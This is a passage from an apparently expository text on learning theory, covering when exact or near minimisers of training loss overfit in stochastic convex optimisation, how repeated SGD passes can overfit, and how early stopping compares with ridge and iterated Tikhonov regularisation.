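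Three kinds of failure are easy to confuse. In the first, some exact minimisers predict badly and others predict well, so the outcome depends on which one the solver returns. In the second, the only exact minimiser predicts badly, so an exact solver must fail but a slightly inexact one may not. In the third, every near-minimiser up to some tolerance ρ predicts badly, so any solver that reaches this tolerance fails.

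### Some minimisers fail

In 2009 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave an example with the loss ‖α⊙w‖, the unseen-coordinate loss without its quadratic term. The unit vector along an unseen coordinate has training loss 0, the lowest possible, but population risk ½. But such a coordinate is likely to exist only if d is of order 2^n.

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the dimension to 6n. For 10,000 examples that means 60,000 parameters instead of 2^10,000. His construction uses the fact that a space of dimension d has room for 2^(d/6) unit vectors of which no two have an inner product above ½. Each example is a random subset V of these vectors, containing each one with probability ½, and the loss is

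ℓ(w; V) = max{½, the largest u·w over all u in V}.

A given vector is missing from all n training subsets with probability 2^(−n). If n ≤ d/6, there are at least 2^n vectors, so the probability that at least one is missing from every subset is more than ½. At a missing vector the training loss is ½, which is the minimum. A new example contains that vector half the time and then has loss 1, so the population risk is ¾. The lowest population risk is ½, at w = 0, so the excess risk is ¼.

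Smoothness does not prevent overfitting. Feldman also built a version with β = 1 in which some exact minimiser has excess risk 1/128, again for n ≤ d/6. Adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights does not prevent it either.

But w = 0 also minimises Feldman's training loss exactly, and it predicts well. The solver fails only if it breaks ties by what *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) calls an adversarial rule.

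### The worst-case rate for ERM

Feldman's example can be adapted to any target excess risk ε below ¼. If each vector belongs to V with probability 2ε instead of ½, a missing vector has excess risk ε, and one is likely to exist for n up to d/(32ε). ERM can therefore need on the order of d/ε examples. Uniform convergence needs on the order of d/ε², and this gap left open how many examples ERM requires.

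The 2024 bound of d/ε + 1/ε² by Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff settled this, up to logarithms. Burla and Livni write it as a rate: the worst-case excess risk of ERM is of order

d/n + 1/√n.

With n = 10,000 and constants set to 1, this rate is 0.02 for d = 100, compared with 0.1 from √(d/n). For d = 1,000 it is 0.11, compared with 0.32. Once d reaches n, the rate no longer guarantees anything.

One might hope that a natural solver would avoid the bad minimisers. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that GD does not. For T up to order d³, he constructs problems on which the excess risk of GD is at least of order

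min{d/n, 1} × min{η√T, 1}.

With the usual step size η = 1/√T, the second factor is 1, and for T up to order n^1.5 GD does no better than the worst exact minimiser. If d is larger than n, GD needs at least order 1/ε⁴ steps to reach excess risk ε. For ε = 1/√n this is n² steps, matching the stability bound for GD. Livni's result shows that GD itself is slow on these problems, not that the stability proof is loose.

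### A single bad minimiser

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also removed the ties. In a space of infinite dimension, they added the term

0.01 Σ 2^(−i) (w_i − 1)²

to the loss ‖α⊙w‖. The sum is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no flat stretches, so the minimiser is unique. Any finite sample leaves some coordinate unseen, and only the added term depends on the weight there. Without the constraint on w, the minimiser would set that weight to 1, so the constrained minimiser must lie on the surface of the unit ball. Every point on the surface has population risk at least ½, because ‖α⊙w‖ is at least ‖α⊙w‖² inside the ball, and the average of ‖α⊙w‖² is ½‖w‖². At w = 0 the population risk is only 0.01.

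This failure depends on extremely small differences in training loss. Moving along coordinate j lowers the added term by at most 0.01 × 2^(−j), and with n examples the first unseen coordinate typically has index around 2^n. With 20 examples, the reduction in training loss is therefore about 2^(−1,000,000), which is too small for any real solver to detect. Burla and Livni point out that near-minimisers with an exponentially small tolerance can predict well in this example.

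Feldman asked whether the same thing could happen in dimension proportional to n, and whether the bad minimiser's training loss could be lower than that of every good point by at least 1/poly(d). If so, GD could find the bad solution in a reasonable number of steps.

### Every near-minimiser fails

In February 2026, Burla and Livni answered yes to both questions. For every n, there is a problem in dimension d = 6n with convex 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball, and a tolerance ρ of order n^(−3/2), for which the following holds. With probability at least ½, every ρ-ERM has excess risk above a positive constant that does not depend on n. For n = 10,000, n^(−3/2) is 0.000001.

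Adding random linear terms, the obvious way to break ties in Feldman's example, can't tilt the training loss towards a bad vector. Averages of linear losses converge uniformly, so the tilt is close to its expected value in every direction. That expected value is fixed in advance, while the bad vector depends on the sample. Burla and Livni instead use the noise to record which examples the sample contains, and a further function converts the record into a bad vector.

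An example is a random number from 1 to 2n. A sample of size n contains at most half of these numbers, so a new example is unseen with probability at least ½. Write b for the pattern of 2n signs that has −1 at the numbers in the sample and +1 at the others. An error-correcting code assigns to every possible pattern v a unit vector u_v in 4n dimensions, so that any two of these vectors differ in at least a fraction q of their entries. The parameter w has a message part with 2n coordinates and a code part with 4n. The loss adds up four terms:

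1. A version of Feldman's function acts on the code part. For example i, it is the larger of a fixed floor and the largest inner product of the code part with any u_v whose pattern v has +1 at position i. The sample's own pattern b has −1 at every training example. Pointing the code part at u_b therefore keeps the training loss at the floor but raises the loss on every unseen number.
2. A linear term acts on the message part. Its coefficients average to zero over all 2n numbers, so it has no effect on the population risk. On the sample they don't cancel, and the training loss falls as the signs of the message approach b.
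3. A link function connects the two parts. It is the larger of zero and the maximum, over all patterns v, of γ v·(message) − γ′ u_v·(code), with small positive constants γ and γ′. When the message has the signs of b, the maximum is at v = b, and moving the code part towards u_b lowers the loss.
4. Small quadratic penalties make the minimiser unique and keep it inside the ball.

The link function is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. At the training minimum, the code part is a multiple of u_b. Its length can be ⅓, in which case the loss on an unseen number is q/6 above the floor. A new example has an unseen number at least half the time, so the exact minimiser has excess risk at least q/12. These losses have slope up to 7, so rescaling them to L = 1 divides the bound by 7, giving q/84.

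The exact minimiser ŵ therefore has high population risk, and strong convexity implies the same for sufficiently accurate near-minimisers. The loss is λ-strongly convex with λ of order n^(−3/2), so every point whose loss is within ρ of the minimum lies within √(2ρ/λ) of ŵ. If ρ is a small enough multiple of λ, this distance is a small constant, and the population risk at such a point cannot be much lower than at ŵ. The same inequality earlier extended good guarantees from ŵ to w̃.

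The exponent 3/2 comes from the link function. Each entry of the message is of order 1/√n and γ is of order 1/n, so changing one sign in v changes the first term of the link by only about n^(−3/2). The second term has to be smaller than that, or the maximum could occur at the wrong pattern. Moving towards u_b therefore lowers the training loss by only about n^(−3/2). Setting the code part to zero while leaving the message unchanged gives a point with a shortfall of this order but an excess risk of only about 1/√n, so the harmful tolerance in this problem cannot be larger than order n^(−3/2).

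### More curvature, less harm

For exact ERM on strongly convex losses, the stability bound was of order 1/(λn). With λ = n^(−3/2) this is √n, which is vacuous, so the two results do not conflict. Burla and Livni also cover larger λ. For λ between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), they construct a problem in the same dimension where, with probability at least ½, every near-minimiser with ρ of order 1/(λn³) has excess risk at least of order 1/(λn^1.5). For n = 10,000, with constants set to 1:

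| Curvature λ | Harmful tolerance ρ | Lower bound on excess risk | Upper bound for exact ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

When λ is below 1/n (0.0001 here), accurate ERM can be worse than the 1/√n that a single pass achieves. The two bounds differ by a factor of √n throughout this range, and the true rate is unknown. Burla and Livni note that the upper bound has the right order once λ reaches 1/√n.

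### Long runs of gradient descent

After T steps with step size η, the training loss of gradient descent (GD) exceeds the minimum by order η + 1/(ηT). When η is small and ηT is at least of order n^1.5, this gap is within the tolerance at which every near-minimiser overfits, so GD must overfit on these problems. Earlier lower bounds for small step sizes applied only to runs of order 2^n steps.

For shorter runs, Burla and Livni analyse the path of GD directly. They adjust the constants in the construction and show by induction that the message keeps the signs of b at every step, while the code part moves steadily towards u_b. If ηT > √n, there is a problem in dimension 6n where, with probability at least ½, the excess risk of GD is at least of order

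√(ηT/n^1.5),

up to a constant limit. The term in the stability bound that grows with the length of the run is ηT/n. For n = 10,000:

| ηT | Lower bound √(ηT/n^1.5) | Upper bound ηT/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 |

At ηT = √n = 100, the edge of the theorem's range, the two both equal 0.01, as does 1/(ηT). Running GD longer lowers the training loss further, but on these problems it raises the population risk. A worst-case guarantee of order 1/√n therefore requires stopping near this point.

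The middle row is unresolved. At ηT = n the stability bound is vacuous, but the lower bound is n^(−1/4), which still shrinks as n grows. Livni had asked whether GD can learn in any dimension when its stability bound no longer shrinks with n. It cannot at ηT = n^1.5, but it might learn at a slow rate when ηT is between n and n^1.5.

The full upper bound also contains η√T, and keeping that term at 0.01 takes runs of 10⁸ steps in the first row, 10¹² in the second and 10¹⁶ in the third. With fewer and larger steps, Livni's lower bound of order η√T applies instead.

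Without the restriction to a ball, GD can reach an error of order ηT/n even in one dimension, because w can drift to a distance of order √n, where the losses have no fixed bound. Burla and Livni regard this as a sign that the problem is ill-posed rather than a defect in GD.

### The second pass of SGD

Single-pass SGD avoids all of these constructions, because each gradient comes from a new example. The protection ends as soon as examples repeat. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that from the end of the second pass the worst-case excess risk is of order

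η√T + 1/(ηT),

up to a constant limit, where T counts the steps in all passes. With η = 1/√n, the best choice for one pass, the first term is already √2 after two passes. A run with excess risk of order 1/√n after n steps can thus have constant excess risk after 2n. The examples may come in the same order in both passes or in a new one.

The construction has about 512n dimensions and again combines a Feldman-type function with one that steers:

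1. During the first pass, SGD stays at zero in the main coordinates, where zero is a valid slope. Other coordinates of w record the examples it has used.
2. After n steps, w contains a record of the whole sample. With probability at least ½, some vector u in Feldman's collection belongs to none of the training subsets.
3. The steering function has kinks, and its slopes now move w towards u, a block of coordinates at a time. No training example pushes back, since none contains u, but about half of new examples do.

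In the first pass, the slopes cannot depend on examples that SGD hasn't reached yet, so they cannot be used to select a u that all of those examples miss.

A smaller step size limits the damage but slows the descent. For at most n passes, the stability bound matches the lower bound to within constant factors. The table gives the best step size for n = 10,000, with constants set to 1 and the term ηT/n included.

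| Passes | Best η | Order of worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000007 | 0.028 |

In the worst case, it takes about n passes to get back to the order of risk that one pass achieves. Smooth losses behave differently, since their stability bound improved slightly between one pass and ten. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave the exact rate for smooth losses open. They also leave open what happens during the second pass, because their lower bound applies only from the end of that pass.

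Drawing examples at random with replacement delays the effect. After n draws, about 37% of the sample has not been drawn, and Koren and colleagues' guarantee of order 1/√n holds. After about n log n draws (92,000 for n = 10,000), SGD has drawn every example at least once with probability at least ½. Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that the same lower bound then applies.

The paper also shows that benign underfitting, in which a single pass predicts well despite a high training loss, can occur in a dimension of only order n log n. Koren and colleagues' construction needed a dimension exponential in n.

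### How other methods learn the same problems

Single-pass SGD, ridge-penalised ERM and GD with small steps all achieve excess risk of order 1/√n on every problem in this setting, including the one where every accurate near-minimiser fails. That failure does not extend to them because none of them accurately minimises the training loss.

For n = 10,000, the harmful tolerance is of order 0.000001. The ridge method with λ = 1/√n = 0.01 minimises the training loss plus a penalty of at most λ/2, so its shortfall in training loss can be as large as 0.005. GD with n² steps of size n^(−3/2) has a shortfall of order 0.01. These values are thousands of times the harmful tolerance. Single-pass SGD may have an even larger shortfall, as in benign underfitting.

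Every problem in this setting has some near-minimiser with a tolerance of order 1/√n that predicts well. It is an open question whether there are problems in which every near-minimiser overfits at some tolerance between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), a range that includes the common default ρ = 1/n. Even when some near-minimisers predict well, others may not, so a small ρ alone does not prevent overfitting when d is of order n or more.

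### How much worst cases matter

One can object that these problems are artificial, because the link function takes a maximum over 2^(2n) sign patterns and nobody fits a model with such a loss. Burla and Livni acknowledge that the problems they study are not typical, although the minimisers are.

Burla and Livni start from the fact that SGD, regularised ERM and stable versions of GD succeed on every convex problem, not only on typical ones. Other researchers have suggested that large models predict well because most solutions that fit the data are good, so even a random choice among them would work. If all convex problems had this property, it could explain why these methods succeed. But the methods also succeed on Burla and Livni's example, where every near-minimiser of the empirical risk overfits, so the explanation must involve how the method chooses its solution.

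This answers a question about explanations well, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular dataset is dangerous. The proved constants are also small, which is another reason for caution. In Burla and Livni's proof, q is below ½. Even if the curvature is chosen to favour the lower bound and the tolerance is set to half of the gap, the guaranteed excess risk is below 0.003, and the tolerance is about 10⁻¹³ for n = 10,000. The guaranteed excess risk is larger than 1/√n only for samples larger than about 110,000. For 34 or more passes of SGD, the corresponding constant is about 0.00004. The theorems establish how the risk scales with n, but they don't show that a second pass is harmful at any ordinary sample size.

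Feldman gives a version of his result that is less open to the objection that it is artificial. It uses an error-correcting code and has only d/2 different examples, and each loss takes time proportional to d to compute. For n ≤ d/4, every possible sample has an exact minimiser with excess risk above a constant.

These failures cannot occur when the loss depends on w only through a linear score with bounded features, as in logistic regression or the SVM on a ball. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state a dimension-free uniform convergence bound of order 1/√n for such losses, so even exact minimisers generalise. Vansover-Hager and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated passes of SGD can overfit on these losses as they do in general.

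## When stopping early lowers the test loss

Stopping early can improve predictions even when the exact minimiser generalises. This is clearest for least squares, because the path of gradient descent has an exact formula there.

The regression loss in this section is the squared error (y − w·x)², where x is the input vector and y equals w*·x plus noise with variance τ². GD follows the gradient of half this loss, which keeps factors of 2 out of the formulas. Excess risks are measured in the full squared error, so they are twice those for half the loss.

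### The fraction that each direction has reached

The inputs in the sample have d perpendicular principal directions. Along each one, half the training loss is a parabola ½σ(w − ŵ)² plus a constant. Here w and ŵ stand for the coordinates in that direction, and the curvature σ is the average squared input along it. The directions don't interact, so one step of GD gives

w_{t+1} − ŵ = (1 − ησ)(w_t − ŵ).

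A run that starts at zero has distance ŵ to cover, and after t steps a fraction (1 − ησ)^t of it remains:

w_t = [1 − (1 − ησ)^t] ŵ.

With η = 1, five steps recover 97% of the exact solution in a direction of curvature 0.5, but only 4.9% in a direction of curvature 0.01.

Ridge regression adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to half the training loss. In a direction with curvature σ, the minimum satisfies σ(w − ŵ) + λw = 0, so ridge regression recovers a fraction σ/(σ + λ) of the exact solution ŵ. Early stopping and ridge regression are therefore both spectral filters, meaning that they multiply the exact solution in each direction by a fraction that depends on the curvature.

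For small steps, the gradient descent fraction 1 − (1 − ησ)^t is close to 1 − e^(−x), where x = ηtσ. If we set λ = 1/(ηt), the ridge fraction becomes x/(1 + x). In flat directions, where x is small, both fractions are close to x, which explains the rule of thumb λ ≈ 1/(ηt).

| x = ηtσ | GD, 1 − e^(−x) | Ridge, x/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
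| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.91 |

In steep directions, gradient descent closes the remaining distance exponentially fast, while ridge still leaves about 1/x of it, so no single λ makes the two filters equal at every curvature.

### Two directions, one worth fitting

Take n = 100, noise variance τ² = 1, curvatures 1 and 0.01, and true coefficients 1 and 0.1. Suppose that the sample has the same principal directions and curvatures as the population. The exact solution ŵ then has the right mean in each direction, with variance τ²/(nσ), which is 0.01 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one. If a method recovers a fraction q of ŵ in a direction with true coefficient a, that direction contributes

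σ(1 − q)²a² + q²τ²/n

to the expected excess risk. The first term is squared bias, from shrinking the true coefficient. The second is variance, from fitting noise.

The exact solution has q = 1 in both directions and expected excess risk 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. One step with η = 1 also gives q = 1 in the steep direction, which still contributes 0.01. In the flat direction it gives q = 0.01, which contributes 0.01 × 0.99² × 0.01 + 0.01² × 0.01 = 0.000099. The total is 0.0101, about half the excess risk of the exact solution.

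The training loss is still well above its minimum at that point. The expected shortfall in the flat direction is 0.01 × 0.99² × (0.01 + 1) = 0.0099, where the last factor is the expected square of ŵ.

| Steps, η = 1 | q in the flat direction | Expected training shortfall | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.0083 | 0.0102 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.0014 | 0.0140 |
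| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.00000000002 | 0.0200 |

After one step, the expected optimisation error F(w̃) − F(ŵ) is −0.0099, almost exactly the negative of the shortfall. The gain doesn't depend on the large step, since with η = 0.1, about 45 steps bring the excess risk to 0.0100.

The best fraction in each direction is a²/(a² + τ²/(nσ)), which is 0.99 for the steep direction and 0.0099 for the flat one. GD comes close to both because the steep direction here also has the stronger signal. To match these fractions, ridge would need a penalty of τ²/(na²), which is 0.01 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one, but it uses the same λ for both. The best single value is λ ≈ 0.029, which gives an excess risk of 0.0110. The rule λ = 1/(ηt) would give λ = 1, which halves the coefficient in the steep direction and raises the excess risk to 0.25.

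GD does solve a penalised problem exactly if each direction can have its own penalty. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives this penalty as σ/[(1 − ησ)^(−t) − 1]. For the single step, the penalty is 0 in the steep direction and 0.99 in the flat one. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extends the equivalence to almost any sequence of step sizes. With very large steps the penalty can be negative, because GD then overshoots ŵ.

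### Early stopping against the best ridge penalty

Ali and colleagues show that early-stopped GD with infinitesimal steps has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge with λ = 1/(ηt), whatever the stopping time. In a direction where the loss has curvature s, let x = ηts. GD leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the coefficient unfitted, which is never more than ridge's 1/(1 + x), so its bias is no larger. The fraction it fits is at most 1.2985 times ridge's. Variance is proportional to the square of that fraction, so it is at most 1.69 times ridge's, and the same bound holds for the total risk.

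This argument covers the error in w and the prediction error at the training inputs, for every w*. For new inputs, whose principal directions may differ from the sample's, Ali and colleagues had to average over all directions of w*. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) avoids this averaging but makes stronger assumptions about the inputs. It shows that for every correctly specified linear regression with a bounded signal-to-noise ratio, GD with a suitable stopping time has an excess risk at most an unspecified constant times ridge's. The reverse is false, since ridge's excess risk can be larger than GD's by a power of n, even with the best λ.

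*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that optimal ridge can be nearly efficient in high dimensions, while optimal early stopping cannot. This is compatible with GD beating ridge on some problems, because which method does better depends on the signal. If w* is equally likely to point in any direction, and signal and noise are Gaussian, ridge with the right λ is the best possible method, so GD can at best match it. Ali and colleagues prove that in this case, when both methods are optimally tuned, GD's risk is at most 1.22 times ridge's. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the factor was 1.0036. When the signal lies mostly in steep directions, GD can do better than ridge, by a margin that can grow with n.

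With momentum, gradient descent stopped at time √(2/λ), instead of 1/λ, corresponds to ridge regression with penalty λ. *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) shows that its risk is then at most 1.54 times ridge's.

### Choosing the stopping time

The best number of steps depends on the unknown w*. The stability bound gave a stopping time based only on worst-case constants, but in regression we can use the curvatures to choose a better one. Most of the theory concerns kernel regression, which is least squares on a long, often infinite list of features defined by a similarity function, the kernel. The curvatures in kernel regression decrease towards zero, so GD never finishes fitting the flattest directions.

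Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, compare the actual run on F_n with a hypothetical run on F, both started at zero. The run on F converges to the target. A number r describes how much of the target lies in steep directions, and the sum of σ^(1−2r)a² over all directions must be finite. For r = ½ this means that w* has finite length, and a larger r means an easier target.

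With a constant step size, the imaginary run has root-mean-square distance of order t^(−r) from the target after t steps. The real run strays from the imaginary one by at most order t/√n. The two bounds are equal at t = n^(1/(2r+2)), and squaring the distance gives an excess risk of order n^(−r/(r+1)). With constants set to 1 and n = 10,000:

| r | Stop after | Bound on excess risk | Best rate if nothing is known about the curvatures |
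|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 22 steps | 0.046 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 5 steps | 0.0022 | 0.00063 |

Yao and colleagues describe their rates as suboptimal and report that Bauer and colleagues had reached the optimal rate for r ≥ ½. Decreasing the step size over time delays the stopping point without changing the rate. The rule is hard to apply in practice because it requires r, which nobody knows in advance.

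Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Early Stopping and Non-parametric Regression*, gave a rule that can be computed from the data. They assume that w* has length at most 1 and that the noise variance τ² is known or estimated. Let N(t) be the sum of min{1, ηtσ} over the n curvatures of the sample. It roughly counts the directions that GD has already fitted. Their rule stops just before the first step at which

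τ²N(t)/n > 1/(4e²ηt),

The left side measures variance, which grows as gradient descent fits more directions. The right side is proportional to a bound on the squared bias, which falls with more iterations. Comparing the two is the critical-radius calculation for local Rademacher complexity, with 1/(ηt) in place of r².

Up to the stopping time, the average squared error at the training inputs is at most 4/(eηt) with high probability. After that time, the expected error is at least τ²N(t)/(4n). If all n curvatures are positive, this lower bound tends to τ²/4 as t grows, so the expected error of a run that never stops doesn't vanish, however large n is.

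For curvatures 1/k², N(t) is about 2√(ηt), so the rule stops when ηt is of order n^(2/3). For n = 10,000 and τ = 1, it stops at ηt ≈ 31. The error is of order n^(−2/3), which is the best possible rate for functions of one input with one derivative. Raskutti and colleagues prove the corresponding optimal rates for smoother functions, and a rate of τ²m/n for kernels with only m features.

They also simulated a piecewise linear target with n = 100, noise variance 1 and step size 0.25. The error reached its minimum within about 20 steps and then rose. With more than 50 examples, their rule beat a hold-out rule that trains on half the data and stops when the loss on the other half starts to increase. But hold-out doesn't assume that the target suits the kernel, so it may be safer when that assumption is doubtful.

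Two other stopping rules provably achieve optimal rates. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov, 2020) uses the discrepancy principle, which stops once the training error has fallen to about the noise level. *Adaptive Stopping Rule for Kernel-based Gradient Descent Algorithms* (Chang and Lin, 2020) uses a rule that monitors an effective number of dimensions computed from the sample.

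### When one pass of SGD is too short

A second pass of SGD ruined the solution on the worst convex problems, but in kernel regression, stopping after one pass can be too early. Suppose the curvatures are k^(−a) for some a > 1. Balancing bias against variance requires ηt of order n^(a/(1+2ar)), which gives an excess risk of order n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)). A single pass has only n steps of bounded size, so ηt cannot exceed order n. Wu and colleagues show that this makes one pass suboptimal when r < (a − 1)/(2a).

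For a = 2 the threshold is r = ¼. For a harder target with r = 0.1, n = 10,000 and constants set to 1, GD with the right stopping time has excess risk 0.072, and one pass of SGD has 0.16. SGD with a constant step size would need about 52 passes to progress as far as the GD run. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved in 2018 that multiple passes reach the optimal rate on hard problems like this one, and that the best number of passes grows with n.

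### Logistic regression without a finite minimum

In logistic regression with at least as many independent features as examples, some w classifies every training example correctly. Making that w longer always lowers the training loss, so no exact minimiser exists. Gradient descent drives the training loss to zero while ‖w_t‖ grows without limit, and the direction of w_t approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

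If the labels are noisy, the classifier always misclassifies some new examples, and their loss grows in proportion to ‖w_t‖. The population risk therefore tends to infinity as the training loss tends to zero, which Wu, Bartlett and colleagues prove in a second 2025 paper, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. The predicted probabilities also stay wrong by at least a constant. With a suitable stopping time, however, the excess risk tends to zero for every correctly specified problem with Gaussian inputs.

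The proof uses an inequality for GD on any convex β-smooth training loss, with η ≤ 1/β and a start at zero. For every parameter u,

‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) + F_n(w_t) ≤ F_n(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

If w* has finite length, we can set u = w* and stop as soon as the training loss falls to F_n(w*). Until then the training loss is at least F_n(w*), so the inequality keeps every earlier parameter within ‖w*‖ of w*, and therefore within 2‖w*‖ of the origin. Uniform convergence over a ball of about this size then bounds the excess risk. With early stopping, we don't have to assume separately that the parameters are bounded. We can't compute F_n(w*) in practice, so this guarantee is for an ideally tuned stopping time.

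Early stopping can also lower the error rate, which, unlike the infinite logistic risk, doesn't depend on the length of w. Wu and colleagues show this for a class of problems in which only a few coefficients matter and the number of features is of order n log n. Every classifier that fits all the training labels then has an excess error rate of at least order 1/√(log n), and halving this bound means raising n to the fourth power. Early-stopped GD needs only polynomially many examples for a given error.

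The comparison with ridge extends to logistic regression, though less precisely. For any convex smooth loss, the GD parameter and the ridge parameter with λ = 1/(ηt) are at most 45° apart in direction, and their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. On separable data the distance between the two paths can shrink to zero, but Wu and colleagues give a dataset of two examples on which it grows without limit. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) develops similar inequalities for mirror descent, a relative of GD that measures distance differently, and its corresponding penalties.

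### Iterated Tikhonov regularisation

In all these cases one number, t, controls both how much the method regularises and how well it minimises the training loss. Iterated Tikhonov regularisation separates the two. Tikhonov regularisation is another name for the ridge penalty, and the iterated version applies it K times, each time penalising the distance from the previous solution:

w_k = the minimiser of F_n(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w_{k−1}‖², with w_0 = 0.

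For half the squared loss, each round leaves a fraction λ/(σ + λ) of the remaining distance to ŵ, so K rounds recover 1 − [λ/(σ + λ)]^K of ŵ. One round is ordinary ridge regression. In the example with two directions, two rounds with λ = 0.14 give excess risk 0.0102, compared with 0.0110 for the best single round. A hundred rounds with the same λ bring the excess risk back to 0.02. More rounds therefore mean less regularisation, even with an exact solver in each round.

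The extra rounds remove a limitation of ridge called saturation. Ridge fits steep directions slowly, so its rate stops improving once r exceeds 1. Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2021), in *Beyond Tikhonov*, prove that K rounds achieve the optimal rate for every r up to K, for logistic regression and other losses whose curvature changes in a controlled way. For a very easy target (r = 10.5) and no assumption on how fast the curvatures decrease, the rate is n^(−2/3) for ridge and n^(−20/21) for ten rounds. With n = 10,000 and constants set to 1, these are 0.0022 and 0.00016. In a synthetic classification experiment with a similarly easy target, the measured exponents were 0.72 for one round, 0.87 for three and 0.98 for eight.

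If the solver returns an inexact w_1, the second round uses the wrong centre, and the error carries over. In least squares, the next round multiplies the error in each direction by λ/(σ + λ). Errors therefore shrink quickly in steep directions, where σ is large, but persist in flat ones and can add up over the K rounds.

Beugnot and colleagues measure the error in each round by the Newton decrement, the length of the gradient after rescaling by the curvature. To end with a decrement of at most ε, it is enough for round k to reach

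ε × 1.4^(k−K)/K,

provided ε is small compared with √λ. Early rounds need the most accuracy, since their errors pass through the most later rounds. With K = 8 and ε = 0.001, the first round must reach 0.000012 and the last 0.000125. The excess risk then grows by at most a constant times ε. The proved constant can be as large as 4,300, although Beugnot and colleagues expect it to be about ten times smaller in practice.

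This bound is linear in the solver's error as measured by the decrement. The squared decrement is about twice the shortfall in the penalised training loss, so the added risk is again of order √ρ in terms of that shortfall. Newton-type solvers can meet such tolerances with little computation, so K rounds take roughly K times as much computation as one. Choosing K is a statistical decision that can be made using a validation set, while ε should simply be small.

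### When there is nothing to gain

In least squares with noise, fitting slightly less than the exact solution reduces the variance in proportion to the reduction in q, but adds bias only in proportion to the square of that reduction. Sonthalia and colleagues use this to show that, for any inputs, GD with a constant step size of at most 1/β has some finite stopping time that beats the exact solution on average over random coefficients of equal variance. But the gain can be negligible. If the true coefficients in the example are 0.1 and 10 instead of 1 and 0.1, the flat direction matters more, and the best run takes 459 steps and improves on the exact solution by only 0.5%.

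Without noise, the variance term vanishes. If the sample also determines every coefficient, the exact solution has no excess risk, so stopping early can only add bias. Similarly, Wu and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, earlier guarantees for early-stopped gradient descent on noiseless, separable populations don't imply any benefit from stopping.

A sufficiently strong ridge penalty also removes the gain from stopping early. Suppose the coefficients are random with mean zero and common variance s². The best fraction in each direction is then the ridge fraction with λ = τ²/(ns²). If GD minimises a training loss that includes a penalty of at least this size, its final solution shrinks every coefficient at least as much as it should, and stopping before convergence shrinks them further. Sonthalia and colleagues prove that early stopping does not help in this case for general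 step-size schedules.

A rapidly decreasing step size can have the same effect. With η = 1/t² at step t, the step sizes add up to less than 1.65, so even an endless run recovers only 1.6% of ŵ's component in the flat direction of the original example. The run's excess risk is 0.0101, the same as after one step, and stopping early would gain nothing.

In very high dimensions, the fully converged solution may already shrink important coefficients too much. Wu and colleagues construct a regression with one important direction and at least n² directions of tiny curvature that carry no signal. GD can fit the labels partly through these other directions, which act like a built-in ridge penalty on the important one. At every stopping time, the excess risk of GD is at least of order n^(−0.2), even without noise. A shorter run fits the important direction even less, whereas a negative ridge penalty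 would help. One pass of SGD achieves excess risk of order (log n)/n on the same problem, but only for enormous samples. At n = 10,000, it would have fitted about an eighth of the important coefficient.

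## How accurately to optimise on a fixed computing budget

The best stopping times for regression depended on noise and curvature, and there was no limit on computing time. When computing time is limited, time spent lowering the tolerance ρ cannot be used to process more examples or fit a larger model.

### Small-scale and large-scale problems

Bottou and Bousquet turn this into an optimisation problem. Choose the model, the number of examples n and the tolerance ρ to minimise

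approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error,

subject to a limit on n and a limit on computing time. A larger model and more examples both take more time, while a larger ρ saves it.

They call a problem small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples, and large-scale if it is limited by computing time. The label depends on the budget as well as the size of the dataset, so a billion examples with unlimited time is a small-scale problem. In a small-scale problem, one should use all the data and make ρ negligible, unless stopping early improves predictions. In a large-scale problem, it can be better to solve less accurately and process more examples, or to leave some examples unused.

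### The time to reach a target

To compare solvers, Bottou and Bousquet fix the model, which takes the approximation error out of the comparison. Besides the dimension d, three numbers describe the problem:

- α, between ½ and 1, is the exponent in their statistical rate ((d/n) log(n/d))^α, to which ρ is added.
- κ is the condition number of the training loss at ŵ.
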